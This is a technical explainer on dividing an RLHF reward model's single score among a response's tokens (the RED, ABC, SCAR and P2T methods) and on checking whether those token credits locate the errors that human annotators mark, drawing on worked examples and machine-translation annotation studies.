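# Checking whether token-level rewards point to the errors in a response

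## How one score is divided among tokens, and what there is to check

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model normally gives a complete response one score. Since 2024, several research groups have published rules for dividing that score among the response's tokens, so that training can reward one part of a response and penalize another. Tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model produces one at a time. Dividing the score does not by itself guarantee that the penalties fall on the parts that are wrong, so their placement needs to be checked.

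### The single score

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts $x$, each with a response $y_w$ that annotators preferred and a response $y_l$ that they rejected. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the chance of that preference to the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two responses' scores gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps fit the annotators' choices. The annotators pick the better response but do not mark which sentence made the other one worse, and the training objective has no term for that sentence.

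In the reinforcement learning that follows, as Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, set it out, the standard arrangement puts the whole score on the last token, $T$, and nothing on the others:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y)$$

Their example is a question about whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response opens with "Yes", and the reward model gives the full sentence 0.8. All of that score goes to the token that marks the end of the text, so "Yes", the word that answers the question, gets zero. Every token also receives a penalty for drift from the model that training started with, but *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty contains no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

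A single score is awkward to divide among the tokens of a long response. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares a response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt and applies the difference equally to every token. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, Zhang (2026) objects that a decisive choice of tool then gets the same credit or blame as a trivial piece of formatting. Zhang finds that this works reasonably well for a single answer of a thousand to ten thousand tokens, but becomes more of a problem for agents whose runs reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. PPO, an older standard algorithm, also trains a separate network to estimate the expected score at each token. These estimates provide some token-level guidance, though researchers disagree about how good they are.

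Chan and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by having a small model write film reviews and forcing the reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens. Training on the single score became unstable, and the model often lost a good policy it had already learned. Training stayed stable under every rule that spread the score over the tokens, including one that spread it evenly and so gave no information about where a review went right or wrong. Some of the appeal of token credit (the share of a response's score that one token receives) therefore comes from giving every token a number, regardless of its value.

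### Four rules for the division

Researchers call the division itself redistribution. The cheapest idea is to watch the score change as the response grows. A reward model is usually a language model with a small output layer on top, which converts the internal state at the last token into a score. The model computes an internal state at every token, so the same output layer can produce a number at every token too. That number is the prefix score, the reward model's output when it has read the response only up to that point. RED, the method of Li and colleagues, takes successive differences:

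$$c_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so the credits add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. RED trains nothing new. In the published pseudocode it is one subtraction, a list of scores minus the same list shifted by one place. (Zhang describes RED as a linear probe trained on the reward model's internal states. The method has no such probe.)

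RED's weak point is the prefix score. Preference training fits the output layer only at the end of complete responses, so the scores it produces mid-sentence may or may not be sensible. The model also processes text from left to right, so if a claim becomes false only at its fifth word, the penalty falls on that word, even if an editor would delete the first.

Attention Based Credit, or ABC, the method of Chan and colleagues, looks inside the reward model instead. Transformers, the architecture behind these models, build each token's representation as a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and the weights are called attention. ABC takes the weights $\alpha_t$ that the last layer uses when the model produces its score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, rescales them to sum to 1 over the response, and multiplies:

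$$c_t = \alpha_t \, R(x,y)$$

The reward model has already computed these weights to produce the score, so using them takes almost no extra computation. They show how much the last layer drew on a token, but not what the score would have been without it.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, object to ABC on that ground, and also because much of the processing that shapes a score happens in earlier layers. Their own method borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. The players here are $N$ segments of the response. For any subset $S$ of segments, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a text that keeps those segments in place and fills the rest with blank spaces, with $v(\varnothing)$ fixed at zero. The credit of segment $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the segments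 could arrive:

$$c_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{P} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all segments. The credits sum to the full score. An exact calculation needs $2^N$ scorings, so Cao and colleagues use single tokens as segments only in short responses, grammatical phrases in medium ones and whole sentences in long ones. They also replace the exact value with an approximation whose cost grows with the square of $N$. The credit for a segment lands on the segment's last token, and the other tokens in it get zero. All of this assumes that the reward model gives meaningful scores to text full of holes, which the paper lists among its limitations.

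The fourth rule starts from a different kind of scorer. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, not only the complete response, but a step can still run to hundreds of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, ask how far the step's score would move if a null token, a neutral filler, stood in place of token $i$. Their filler is the padding token, which almost never occurs inside a response. Answering the question exactly takes one extra scoring per token. Their method, P2T (process-to-token), estimates all the answers at once from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each token's numerical representation changes:

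$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top} (e_i - e_{\varnothing})$$

$E$ is the sequence of token representations, $e_i$ the one for token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ the one for the null token. The estimate extends a straight line from the present text to the altered one, and the distance between an ordinary word and a padding token is not small. Wu and colleagues themselves call the resulting influences potentially noisy, and they do not use them as rewards directly. By default, a token in a step with reward $R_s$ receives

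$$c_i = R_s + \eta \, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

with the sum running over the tokens of the step and $\eta$ set to 0.5. Each token gets the whole step reward and then a top-up in proportion to the size of its influence. This is not strictly a division, since a step of $n$ tokens hands out $n + \eta$ times its reward. It also keeps the tokens close together: the most influential token possible gets one and a half times what a token with no influence gets.

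### One response under all four

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the response, "It is Sydney.", is split into four tokens, the last being the full stop. In this invented example, the reward model scores the prompt alone at 0, and its prefix scores after each token are 0.5, 0.8, −0.4 and −0.2.

RED's credits are then +0.5, +0.3, −1.2 and +0.2. They sum to the final score, −0.2, and the only penalty is on "Sydney". For ABC, suppose the attention weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the final score gives −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 and −0.08. ABC puts its largest penalty on the full stop rather than the wrong city, and it also penalizes "It" and "is".

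The Shapley calculation is short if the response has two segments, "It is" and "Sydney." Suppose "It is" scores 0.8 alone, "Sydney." scores −0.6 alone, and both together score −0.2. "It is" adds 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its credit is the average, +0.6. "Sydney." adds −0.6 when it comes first and −1.0 when it comes second, so its credit is −0.8. Each segment's credit has the right sign, but the −0.8 is assigned to the last token of "Sydney.", which is again the full stop.

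For P2T, we treat the response as one reasoning step with reward −0.2 and assume the four influences are +0.2, +0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. Their absolute values sum to 1, so the weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1.

| | It | is | Sydney | . | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED, prefix differences | +0.50 | +0.30 | −1.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| ABC, attention | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| SCAR, two segments | 0 | +0.60 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
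| P2T, default | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.90 |

Cao and colleagues compare how ABC and SCAR assign credit to the tokens of a film review. The review finds some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising a "powerful and moving story". ABC gives the final full stop a large share of the credit and the earlier words almost none. SCAR, applied here to single tokens, gives +4.0 to "moving" and penalizes the passage about disturbing scenes. SCAR's developers chose this single example, so it illustrates ABC's failure but doesn't show how common it is.

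### Credit that cannot change sign

Every value in ABC's row of the table is negative. Attention weights are never negative, so whatever their values, every token's credit takes the sign of the final score. ABC therefore penalizes a good opening in a bad response and rewards a false sentence in a good one, most of all if the model attended closely to that sentence.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of limitations. In partial defence, they add that a response with both good and bad parts tends to score near zero, so the misdirected credits are small. That is true in the example, where the sizes of ABC's four credits add up to 0.2 and those of RED's add up to 2.2. But the deserved penalty on "Sydney" also shrinks, from 1.2 to 0.06.

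P2T's default rule has the same limit within a step. It uses the size of each token's influence and ignores the sign. In the example, both "It" and "is" raised the score, but "It" raised it more and so gets a slightly larger penalty. The rule can still reward one step and penalize another, which is an advantage over ABC when the steps are short and the process reward model scores them accurately.

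Wu and colleagues did try a version that keeps the sign:

$$c_i = R_s + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(I_i)\, w_i\, |R_s|$$

The signed version did worse in training, with an average accuracy of 52.6 per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks against 53.8 for the default. They suggest this is because the positive and negative terms are out of balance within a step. The result is not evidence against rewarding the good tokens of a bad step, because the signed version only penalises them less. The weight $w_i$ cannot exceed 1 and $\eta$ is 0.5, so the adjustment is at most half the step's reward and cannot change its sign. In the example, the signed credits are −0.18, −0.19, −0.26 and −0.19.

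Training algorithms commonly subtract an expected score before using a credit, so a negative credit doesn't necessarily make the token less likely. A rule whose credits all have the same sign can also still rank the tokens usefully. P2T's largest penalty in the table is on "Sydney", so it would pass a check based only on which token has the worst credit, but it would fail one that requires the correct tokens to have no penalty. RED and SCAR can pass both checks because their credits take either sign, but this isn't evidence that they do.

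### Two different things to check

Token credit can be checked for faithfulness and for localization. Faithfulness is how well the credit reflects what actually moved the reward model's score, and localization is how well it picks out the errors in the response. Faithfulness depends on the redistribution rule and the reward model. A developer can test it without knowing which claims in the response are true, by changing a token, scoring the text again, and seeing whether the score moves as the credit implied. Testing localization requires someone or something that can identify the errors.

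The theory behind these methods answers neither question. The papers on RED, ABC and SCAR each argue that their redistribution leaves the optimal policy, the best one training could in principle reach, the same as it is under the single score. Li and colleagues observe that any other redistribution would also leave it unchanged, provided the total stays equivalent. Because the argument applies to all of these divisions, it can't be used to tell a good one from a bad one.

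What counts as faithful also depends on the comparison used to decide what moved the score. Zhang points out that a claim about credit must specify the alternative to the action, and that different alternatives define different quantities. RED compares the text with the same text stopped one token earlier, P2T with a version that has padding in one position, and SCAR with many versions full of blanks. ABC makes no comparison. Suppose a response states the same falsehood twice and the reward model subtracts 1 if the falsehood appears anywhere. RED gives −1 to the first mention and 0 to the second. The exact null-token influence is 0 for both, because replacing either mention with a null token leaves the other in place. The Shapley value gives each −0.5. All three results are faithful to the reward model under their own comparisons. An annotator would mark both mentions as errors, which matches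 only the Shapley credits.

Zhang also ranks the evidence for credit. The strongest comes from experiments that restore the exact earlier state and try a different action, and the weakest comes from predictors and proxies. On that scale, attention weights are a proxy, and an exact null-token replacement is a counterfactual relative to the model. The replacement shows what this reward model would have output, but not whether the reward model is right.

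The early work did not directly check either kind. Li and colleagues write that they could not measure the accuracy of RED's credits because no ground truth exists for token rewards. Instead, they asked 20 annotators to judge whether the credits in 10 examples each were reasonable, considering only the most important words, and 97 per cent of the credit sequences passed. This figure is hard to use because the annotators could only answer reasonable or not, and the paper reports no such test of other credits, such as ABC's or a shuffled set, so we can't tell how many bad divisions would also have passed. The question also mixes faithfulness with localization. An annotator who sees a high credit on "Yes" may approve because "Yes" is correct, or because it would plausibly influence a reward model's score.

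Considering the two separately gives four cases. We call the reward model right about a response if its score fell because of the actual error. This is stricter than requiring low scores for bad responses, since a reward model can give "It is Sydney." a low score for being curt rather than for being wrong.

| Reward model | Credit | Compared with the real error | When the developer edits the text | What needs repair |
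|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | The penalty is on "Sydney" | Changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" raises the score | Nothing |
| Right | Unfaithful | The penalty is elsewhere, perhaps on the full stop | Removing the full stop does little; "Canberra" raises the score | The redistribution rule |
| Wrong | Faithful | The penalty is elsewhere, perhaps on a curt "It is" | A fuller opening raises the score; "Canberra" does not | The reward model |
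| Wrong | Unfaithful | The penalty could be anywhere, "Sydney" included | Edits at the penalized token do little, and so does "Canberra" | Both |

A developer who has only human error marks cannot tell the second case from the third, because the penalty misses the error in both. Telling them apart requires edits to the response. The distinction matters because a better redistribution rule will not fix a reward model that penalizes curtness, and a better reward model will not help if attention weights still assign its penalties to the full stop. Misplaced credit is useful in the third case, because it shows the developer what the reward model is responding to. The third case is unlikely to be rare. The summarization reward model that Cao and colleagues trained agreed with the human preference on only about 74 per cent of held-out pairs, and even that agreement does not show that it was responding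 to the right features.

A check that relies on error marks alone can miss the fourth case. Suppose the reward model gives curt answers low scores, and its attention weights are highest on proper names. Factual errors often occur in proper names, so ABC's penalties would fall on a fair number of real mistakes, and annotators would report good agreement. But the scores would be low because the answers were curt, not because the reward model had detected the mistakes. The agreement would disappear on responses whose errors lie in a verb or a missing "not".

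## What counts as the true location of an error, and how agreement is measured

Checking whether token-level rewards point to errors requires a list of the tokens that are wrong. Researchers get this list in one of four ways: people highlight the error spans, people identify the first wrong step of a solution, another language model does either of these tasks, or the researchers insert an error into a correct response and so know its position. Each method leaves it unclear whether some tokens are wrong, and the measured agreement between the rewards and the list depends on how researchers treat those tokens.

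### Error spans

The most detailed human error marks come from machine translation, where Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the dominant scheme. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which professional translators applied a version of MQM to news translated from English into German and from Chinese into English. The translators read each segment, which is one or more sentences, in the context of its document. They highlight every error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, a minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, and a neutral mark only records a preference. The segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over the translators. A score of 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible.

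| Mark | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whole segment too garbled to mark error by error | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Freitag and colleagues designed their marking rules to produce reliable scores, and their formula ignores the length of a span. Those rules can make the spans misleading when they are reused as token labels. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so unmarked words in a bad segment may still be wrong. A garbled segment gets one mark over its whole length, which labels every token in it as an error. Punctuation accounts for 20.3 per cent of the errors in the English–German data, and nearly all of these punctuation errors are minor. They hardly affect the MQM score, but they make up a fifth of the errors to be located if every span counts once. Where ABC puts its largest credits on full stops, it could gain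 some agreement by accident.

Omissions are harder to handle, because the missing words have no token in the response. Freitag and colleagues told translators to highlight the omitted passage in the source text. Omissions made up 3.6 per cent of the English–German errors and 8.6 per cent of the Chinese–English ones, and 61 per cent of the Chinese–English omissions were major. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a lighter scheme, ESA, which records severities but not categories and marks omissions with a special tag. Neither method identifies which token in the response should be penalised. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction. A reward model that detects the omission may lower its score only at the last token, when it is clear that no warning is coming. RED would then put the penalty on that token, which is arguably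 the right place, but a check against error spans would count it as a false alarm.

Other errors occupy several places at once. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data. The wrong verb also requires the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marks one mistake twice. In "She was born in 1950 and turned 30 in 1990", either year or the age could be the mistake. One annotator may highlight "1990" and another the whole sentence. The second annotator's marks count all ten words as wrong, including "and", so a credit rule that penalizes only "1990" finds one of the ten.

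### First wrong steps, model labels and planted errors

In mathematics, annotators often mark the first wrong step and stop there. Suppose step 3 of a solution claims that 7 × 8 = 54, and step 4 adds 6 to get 60. The addition in step 4 is valid but uses a wrong number, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to call the step wrong. A first-error label avoids this question but leaves the later steps unlabeled. If a researcher counts those steps as correct, a method that keeps penalizing the solution after step 3 may look worse than it is, so it is safer to leave them out of the comparison. The label also marks a step rather than a token, so researchers can't use it to check whether the penalty belongs on "54" or "7". In long reasoning, a model may make a mistake and correct it a few lines later, and the annotation guidelines have to specify whether that counts as an error.

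Language models can mark errors much more cheaply than professional linguists. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) estimates that one pass by a linguist over 10,000 translated segments costs \$48,920, against \$1,720 for a system that merges the marks of three models. But the choice of model affects how many tokens count as wrong. With the same instructions and the same English–Russian translations, Gemini 3 Flash marked about 4 non-trivial errors per segment and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 12, while a human expert marked 5.3. Agreement with model labels can also overstate a reward model's accuracy, because the labelling model and the reward model may make the same mistakes.

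A model can label a reasoning step indirectly by completing the solution from that step many times. The step counts as wrong if no completion reaches the right answer. These labels can be mistaken, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak model may fail even when the step is correct.

A researcher who plants an error knows where that error is, but not where any others are. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of translations with random words to check that annotators were paying attention. In their example, the translation already had a wrong pronoun, and they inserted "squirrels tense" later in the text. A rule that penalized the pronoun would be right, but it would be marked wrong if only the planted error were labeled. A planted error can also create a second one. If someone changes a name in the first sentence of a response, the correct name in the third sentence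 now contradicts it.

### Five measures

Consider the response "Canberra replaced Sydney as seat of government in 1901." It has ten tokens if each word and the full stop are one token each. Two are wrong: the previous seat of government was Melbourne, and the move took place in 1927. Suppose a redistribution rule gives these credits:

| Token | Credit | Rank, lowest credit first |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.3 | 10 |
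| replaced | +0.1 | 8 |
| **Sydney** | −0.9 | 1 |
| as | 0.0 | 7 |
| seat | +0.2 | 9 |
| of | −0.1 | 6 |
| government | −0.4 | 3 |
| in | −0.2 | 5 |
| **1901** | −0.3 | 4 |
| . | −0.6 | 2 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong token has lower credit than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. If $W$ is the set of wrong tokens and $G$ the set of correct ones,

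$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|G|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in G}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i < c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

The 2 wrong tokens and 8 correct tokens form 16 pairs. "Sydney" has lower credit than all 8 correct tokens, and "1901" has lower credit than all but "government" and the full stop. The AUC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. Random credit gives an average AUC of 0.5, whatever the length of the response or the number of errors. But one short response is weak evidence. The two wrong tokens can occupy 45 different pairs of ranks, 4 of which give an AUC of 0.875 or more, so random credit would do this well about 9 per cent of the time.

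Recall@K is the share of wrong tokens that are among the K tokens with the lowest credit. Here it is 0.5 for K = 1, 2 or 3, and 1.0 for K = 4. Assigning credit at random gives an average recall of K/10, which is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the same values of K.

Token F1 and the Matthews correlation need a yes-or-no answer for each token, so the researcher chooses a threshold and flags every token whose credit is at or below it. The result is a count of wrong tokens flagged (TP), correct tokens flagged (FP), wrong tokens missed (FN) and correct tokens left alone (TN). Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that the threshold flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, and the Matthews correlation (MCC) uses all four counts:

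$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

MCC runs from −1 to 1, and random flags average 0. The random value of F1 depends on how many tokens the researcher flags:

| Tokens flagged | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of random flags | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit −0.8 or lower | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
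| Credit −0.5 or lower | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Credit −0.3 or lower | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Any negative credit | 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| All tokens | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | undefined |

The ranking is the same in every row, but F1 ranges from 0.33 to 0.67 depending on the threshold. Zero, the seemingly natural threshold, does worse here than −0.3. For ABC, whose credits all share one sign, a threshold of zero flags either every token or none. Researchers should choose the threshold on separate responses, because choosing the best row after seeing the labels inflates the result.

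First-error F1 has a similar name but a different calculation. ProcessBench, a benchmark of annotated mathematics solutions, uses it for process reward models. One part is the accuracy on solutions that contain an error, $A_{\text{err}}$, where the scorer must name exactly the labelled step. The other is the accuracy on correct solutions, $A_{\text{ok}}$, where it must flag no step at all. The measure is their harmonic mean:

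$$F_1^{\text{first}} = \frac{2\,A_{\text{err}}\,A_{\text{ok}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{ok}}}$$

A scorer that names the right step in 60 per cent of the flawed solutions and marks 90 per cent of the correct ones as error-free gets 0.72. A scorer that never flags an error gets 0, as does one that always flags the first step. Choosing at random among nine steps and "no error" gives 0.1 on both the flawed and the correct solutions, and so 0.1 overall. Naming the step after the error counts as a miss. To use this measure on token credit, a researcher also needs a rule for turning token values into a step, such as taking the first step that contains a token below the threshold.

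### Why the same credit can get different numbers

Most tokens in a typical response are correct, and this affects F1 far more than AUC. Suppose a rule flags 80 per cent of the wrong tokens and 10 per cent of the correct ones in a 1,000-token response. If 200 tokens are wrong, it flags 160 of them and 80 correct ones, and F1 is 0.73. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 of them and 98 correct ones, and F1 is 0.24. MCC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.31. The rule's point on the ROC curve stays the same, because it depends only on the two percentages. This makes AUC easier to compare across datasets, but AUC can also make a rule look better than it is. In a 500-token response with one wrong token, an AUC of 0.95 means that about 25 correct tokens get lower credit than the wrong one.

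Recall@K is the metric most affected by response length. Random credit gets a Recall@5 of 0.5 on a ten-token response and 0.01 on a 500-token response. The number of errors also limits the score, so if 20 tokens are wrong, even a perfect ranking gets a Recall@5 of only 0.25. Setting K to the number of wrong tokens in each response removes that limit, but the random value still depends on length.

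Tokenization can change the AUC even when the penalty stays on the same word. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "1901" into "19" and "01", and the rule gives 0 to the first piece and −0.3 to the second. The response now has eleven tokens, three of them wrong, and the AUC drops from 0.875 to 0.73. SCAR is especially prone to this problem because it credits only the last token of each segment. Summing the credits within each word before ranking avoids it.

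Counting characters instead of tokens avoids dependence on the tokenizer but gives long words more weight. If the researcher flags "Sydney" and the full stop, token F1 is 0.50 and character F1 is 0.71, because "Sydney" has six of the ten wrong characters. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports character F1 alongside a span measure that requires only one shared character for a match. The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of method. Popov and colleagues scored one set of marks by Claude Opus 4.6 against the same expert spans under three rules. F1 was 47.3 out of 100 when any overlap earned full credit, 36.8 when credit depended on the amount of overlap, and 54.1 when a language model judged whether two marks described the same error.

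Pooling tokens from different responses can also inflate AUC. Suppose a bad response has ten tokens, two of them wrong, and a good response has ten tokens with no errors. Every token in the bad response gets a credit of −0.1, and every token in the good one gets +0.1. These credits contain no information about where the errors are, so the AUC within the bad response is 0.5. When the tokens are pooled, each wrong token ties with 8 correct ones and has lower credit than 10. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (4 + 10)/18, or 0.78. The increase comes entirely from the single score that the reward model gave each response. Averaging AUC within responses avoids this, but AUC and Recall@K are undefined for responses without errors. Such responses need a separate check for false alarms. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, for instance, includes an F1 for recognizing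 error-free segments.

### How far people agree

Agreement between annotators is a useful reference point for token credit, but only if it measures whether they mark errors in the same places. Freitag and colleagues found an average pairwise agreement on MQM scores of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English. They sorted each translator's segment scores into seven bands and compared the bands. Two translators who each mark one major error, on different words, both give the segment 5 points and agree perfectly. Agreement calculated the same way was only 0.304 and 0.169 for professionals who rated segments on a seven-point scale. Marking errors therefore seems to make scores more consistent, but that doesn't mean the marks are in the same places.

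Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations, and Popov and colleagues scored the third linguist's spans against those of each of the other two. The average F1 was 45.5, even though one shared character was enough for a match. Agreement was better on serious errors. The third linguist's spans overlapped 65.3 per cent of the errors that the others had rated major or critical. On five other language pairs, the F1 of a second annotator ranged from 16.7 for English–Chinese to 42.9 for Chinese–English.

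Much of the disagreement seems to come from missed errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators their own earlier marks to revise. The translators deleted 10 to 11 per cent of the marks, but added new ones equal to 30 per cent of the original number for Chinese–English and 41 per cent for English–German. Character F1 between different translators was 0.31 to 0.35 on the first pass and 0.36 to 0.39 after both sets of marks had been revised. (A character that both marked with different severities earned half credit.) Revision can also leave false marks in place, because some translators accept whatever is already marked. When Riley and colleagues added false marks to text that no translator had marked, the average translator kept 13 per cent of them for Chinese–English and 25 per cent for English–German.

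Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators miss even obvious errors. MQM annotators marked 76 per cent of the inserted random words and ESA annotators marked 56 per cent, although ESA annotators could also lower the overall score without marking anything. When annotators repeated the same documents two months later, their new marks overlapped with their old ones only about 30 per cent of the time. On the same English–German translations, one group of annotators marked 0.45 errors per segment and another marked 3.37. A credit rule tested against the first group's marks would have far fewer errors to find, and would get a lower precision for the same flags, than against the second group's.

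Low agreement between annotators limits how well token credit can score, but a method can still score higher than annotators do against each other. Suppose each annotator independently finds a share $p$ of the real errors and never marks correct text. Two annotators then have an F1 of $p$ against each other. A perfect error finder would have a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$ against either of them, so its F1 would be $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.625 when $p$ is 0.455. Popov and colleagues' three-model system scored 52.1 out of 100, above the experts' 45.5, but it could do so without being better than experts at translation. Missed errors lower AUC much less. If 10 per cent of tokens are really wrong, the perfect finder's AUC against one such annotator is still about 0.97, because the unmarked errors are only about 6 per cent of the tokens labelled correct. Real annotators also mark correct text and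 tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the actual limits will differ.

Some published figures are higher. *LQM* (2026), which adapts MQM to add more linguistic detail, reports an F1 of 0.82 between annotators when any overlap counts as a match, and a character F1 of 0.76. When the boundaries had to match exactly, F1 was 0.44, so these annotators usually found the same error but disagreed about where it began or ended. *MisSpans* (2026), which covers false claims in fake news, also found much higher agreement on overlapping spans than on exact ones.

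Correcting these figures for chance is awkward, because there is no fixed number of spans that both annotators left unmarked. *MisSpans* uses pairwise F1 for that reason. A researcher who labels every token can count the unmarked tokens and use a chance-corrected measure such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), which concerns text written from structured data, reports a token-level alpha of 0.37 over four error types and 0.02 for one of them.

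A credit rule with a character F1 of 0.35 would score about as well as a second translator on Riley and colleagues' data, but far worse than one on *LQM*'s. A localization score should therefore be reported with a second annotator's score on the same responses, computed with the same matching rule.

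## Agreement with errors marked by people

A brief search found no published study that divides an RLHF reward model's score among tokens and compares the result with errors marked by people, though one may exist. The closest test comes from machine translation, where researchers use neural metrics that resemble reward models. These metrics are trained to imitate human ratings and give each complete translation a single score. Professional translators have marked errors in thousands of translations under the MQM framework, so researchers can divide a metric's score among the tokens and check whether the token scores point to the marked errors.

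### Dividing a translation score

*The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on two translation metrics, COMET and UniTE. Both build on XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and were trained on the same million or so human ratings of whole sentences in 36 language pairs. The ratings measure how good a translation is but don't mark which words are wrong. The test set had about 47,000 segments of news and TED talks, averaging 35 tokens, translated from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English.

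The COMET metric encodes the source text, the translation and a reference (a translation known to be good) separately, and combines the three results at the end. UniTE instead encodes them as one sequence, so its attention can connect a translated word with its counterpart in the source or the reference. It can also score a translation with only the source or only the reference.

Rei and colleagues compared four ways of assigning importance to token $i$ of the translation:

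| Method | Importance of token $i$ | Uses the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | $\max_j \cos(h_i, r_j)$, with a low value suggesting an error | No |
| Gradient size | $\lVert \nabla_{e_i} R \rVert_2$ | Yes |
| Attention | $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ | No |
| Attention × gradient | $\alpha_i^{(k)} \, \lVert \nabla_{v_i^{(k)}} R \rVert_2$ | Yes |

In these formulas, $h_i$ is the encoder's representation of the token, $r_j$ is its representation of a token in the reference or the source, and $e_i$ is the token's input embedding. The weight that attention head $k$ gives the token is $\alpha_i^{(k)}$, and the information the head takes from it is $v_i^{(k)}$. The first method finds the closest match to each translated word and treats words without a good match as suspect. Gradient size measures how quickly the score would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. The last method uses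 the same idea to give less weight to attention that hardly affects the score.

Two of these methods resemble redistribution rules for reward models. ABC also uses attention, and P2T also uses the gradient, although P2T multiplies it by the difference between the token and a null token. The test includes nothing like RED's prefix differences or SCAR's Shapley values. All four tested methods rank tokens by importance and ignore signs, so a word that raised the score a lot can rank as high as one that lowered it.

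The averages over the three language pairs, with AUC first and Recall@K second, were:

| Method | UniTE, source only | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, both | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.604 / 0.262 | 0.653 / 0.314 | 0.646 / 0.309 | 0.679 / 0.352 |
| Gradient size | 0.576 / 0.221 | 0.609 / 0.261 | 0.606 / 0.257 | 0.582 / 0.250 |
| Attention | 0.620 / 0.254 | 0.653 / 0.301 | 0.659 / 0.342 | 0.608 / 0.268 |
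| Attention × gradient | 0.660 / 0.294 | 0.684 / 0.351 | 0.693 / 0.351 | 0.669 / 0.295 |

(For COMET's embedding similarity, the table gives the best of three versions, which compares the translation only with the reference.)

The best AUC, 0.693, is well above chance. At that level, in a 35-token sentence with 4 wrong tokens, about 10 of the 31 correct tokens would still outrank a typical wrong one. The best Recall@K is 0.352. K appears to be the number of wrong tokens in each sentence, so even the best method missed about two thirds of them.

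The recall figures are hard to compare across languages because, with K set this way, random importance scores would have a recall equal to the share of tokens that are wrong, and this share varies by language. The dataset's published counts suggest that, in sentences with errors, it is roughly 21 per cent for English–German, 12 per cent for Chinese–English and 7 per cent for English–Russian. These estimates assume that the error counts are counts of tokens and that each marked span is in a separate sentence of average length. The best UniTE recall follows the same order, at 0.425, 0.383 and 0.248. Much of the apparent weakness on Russian may therefore come from its smaller share of wrong tokens.

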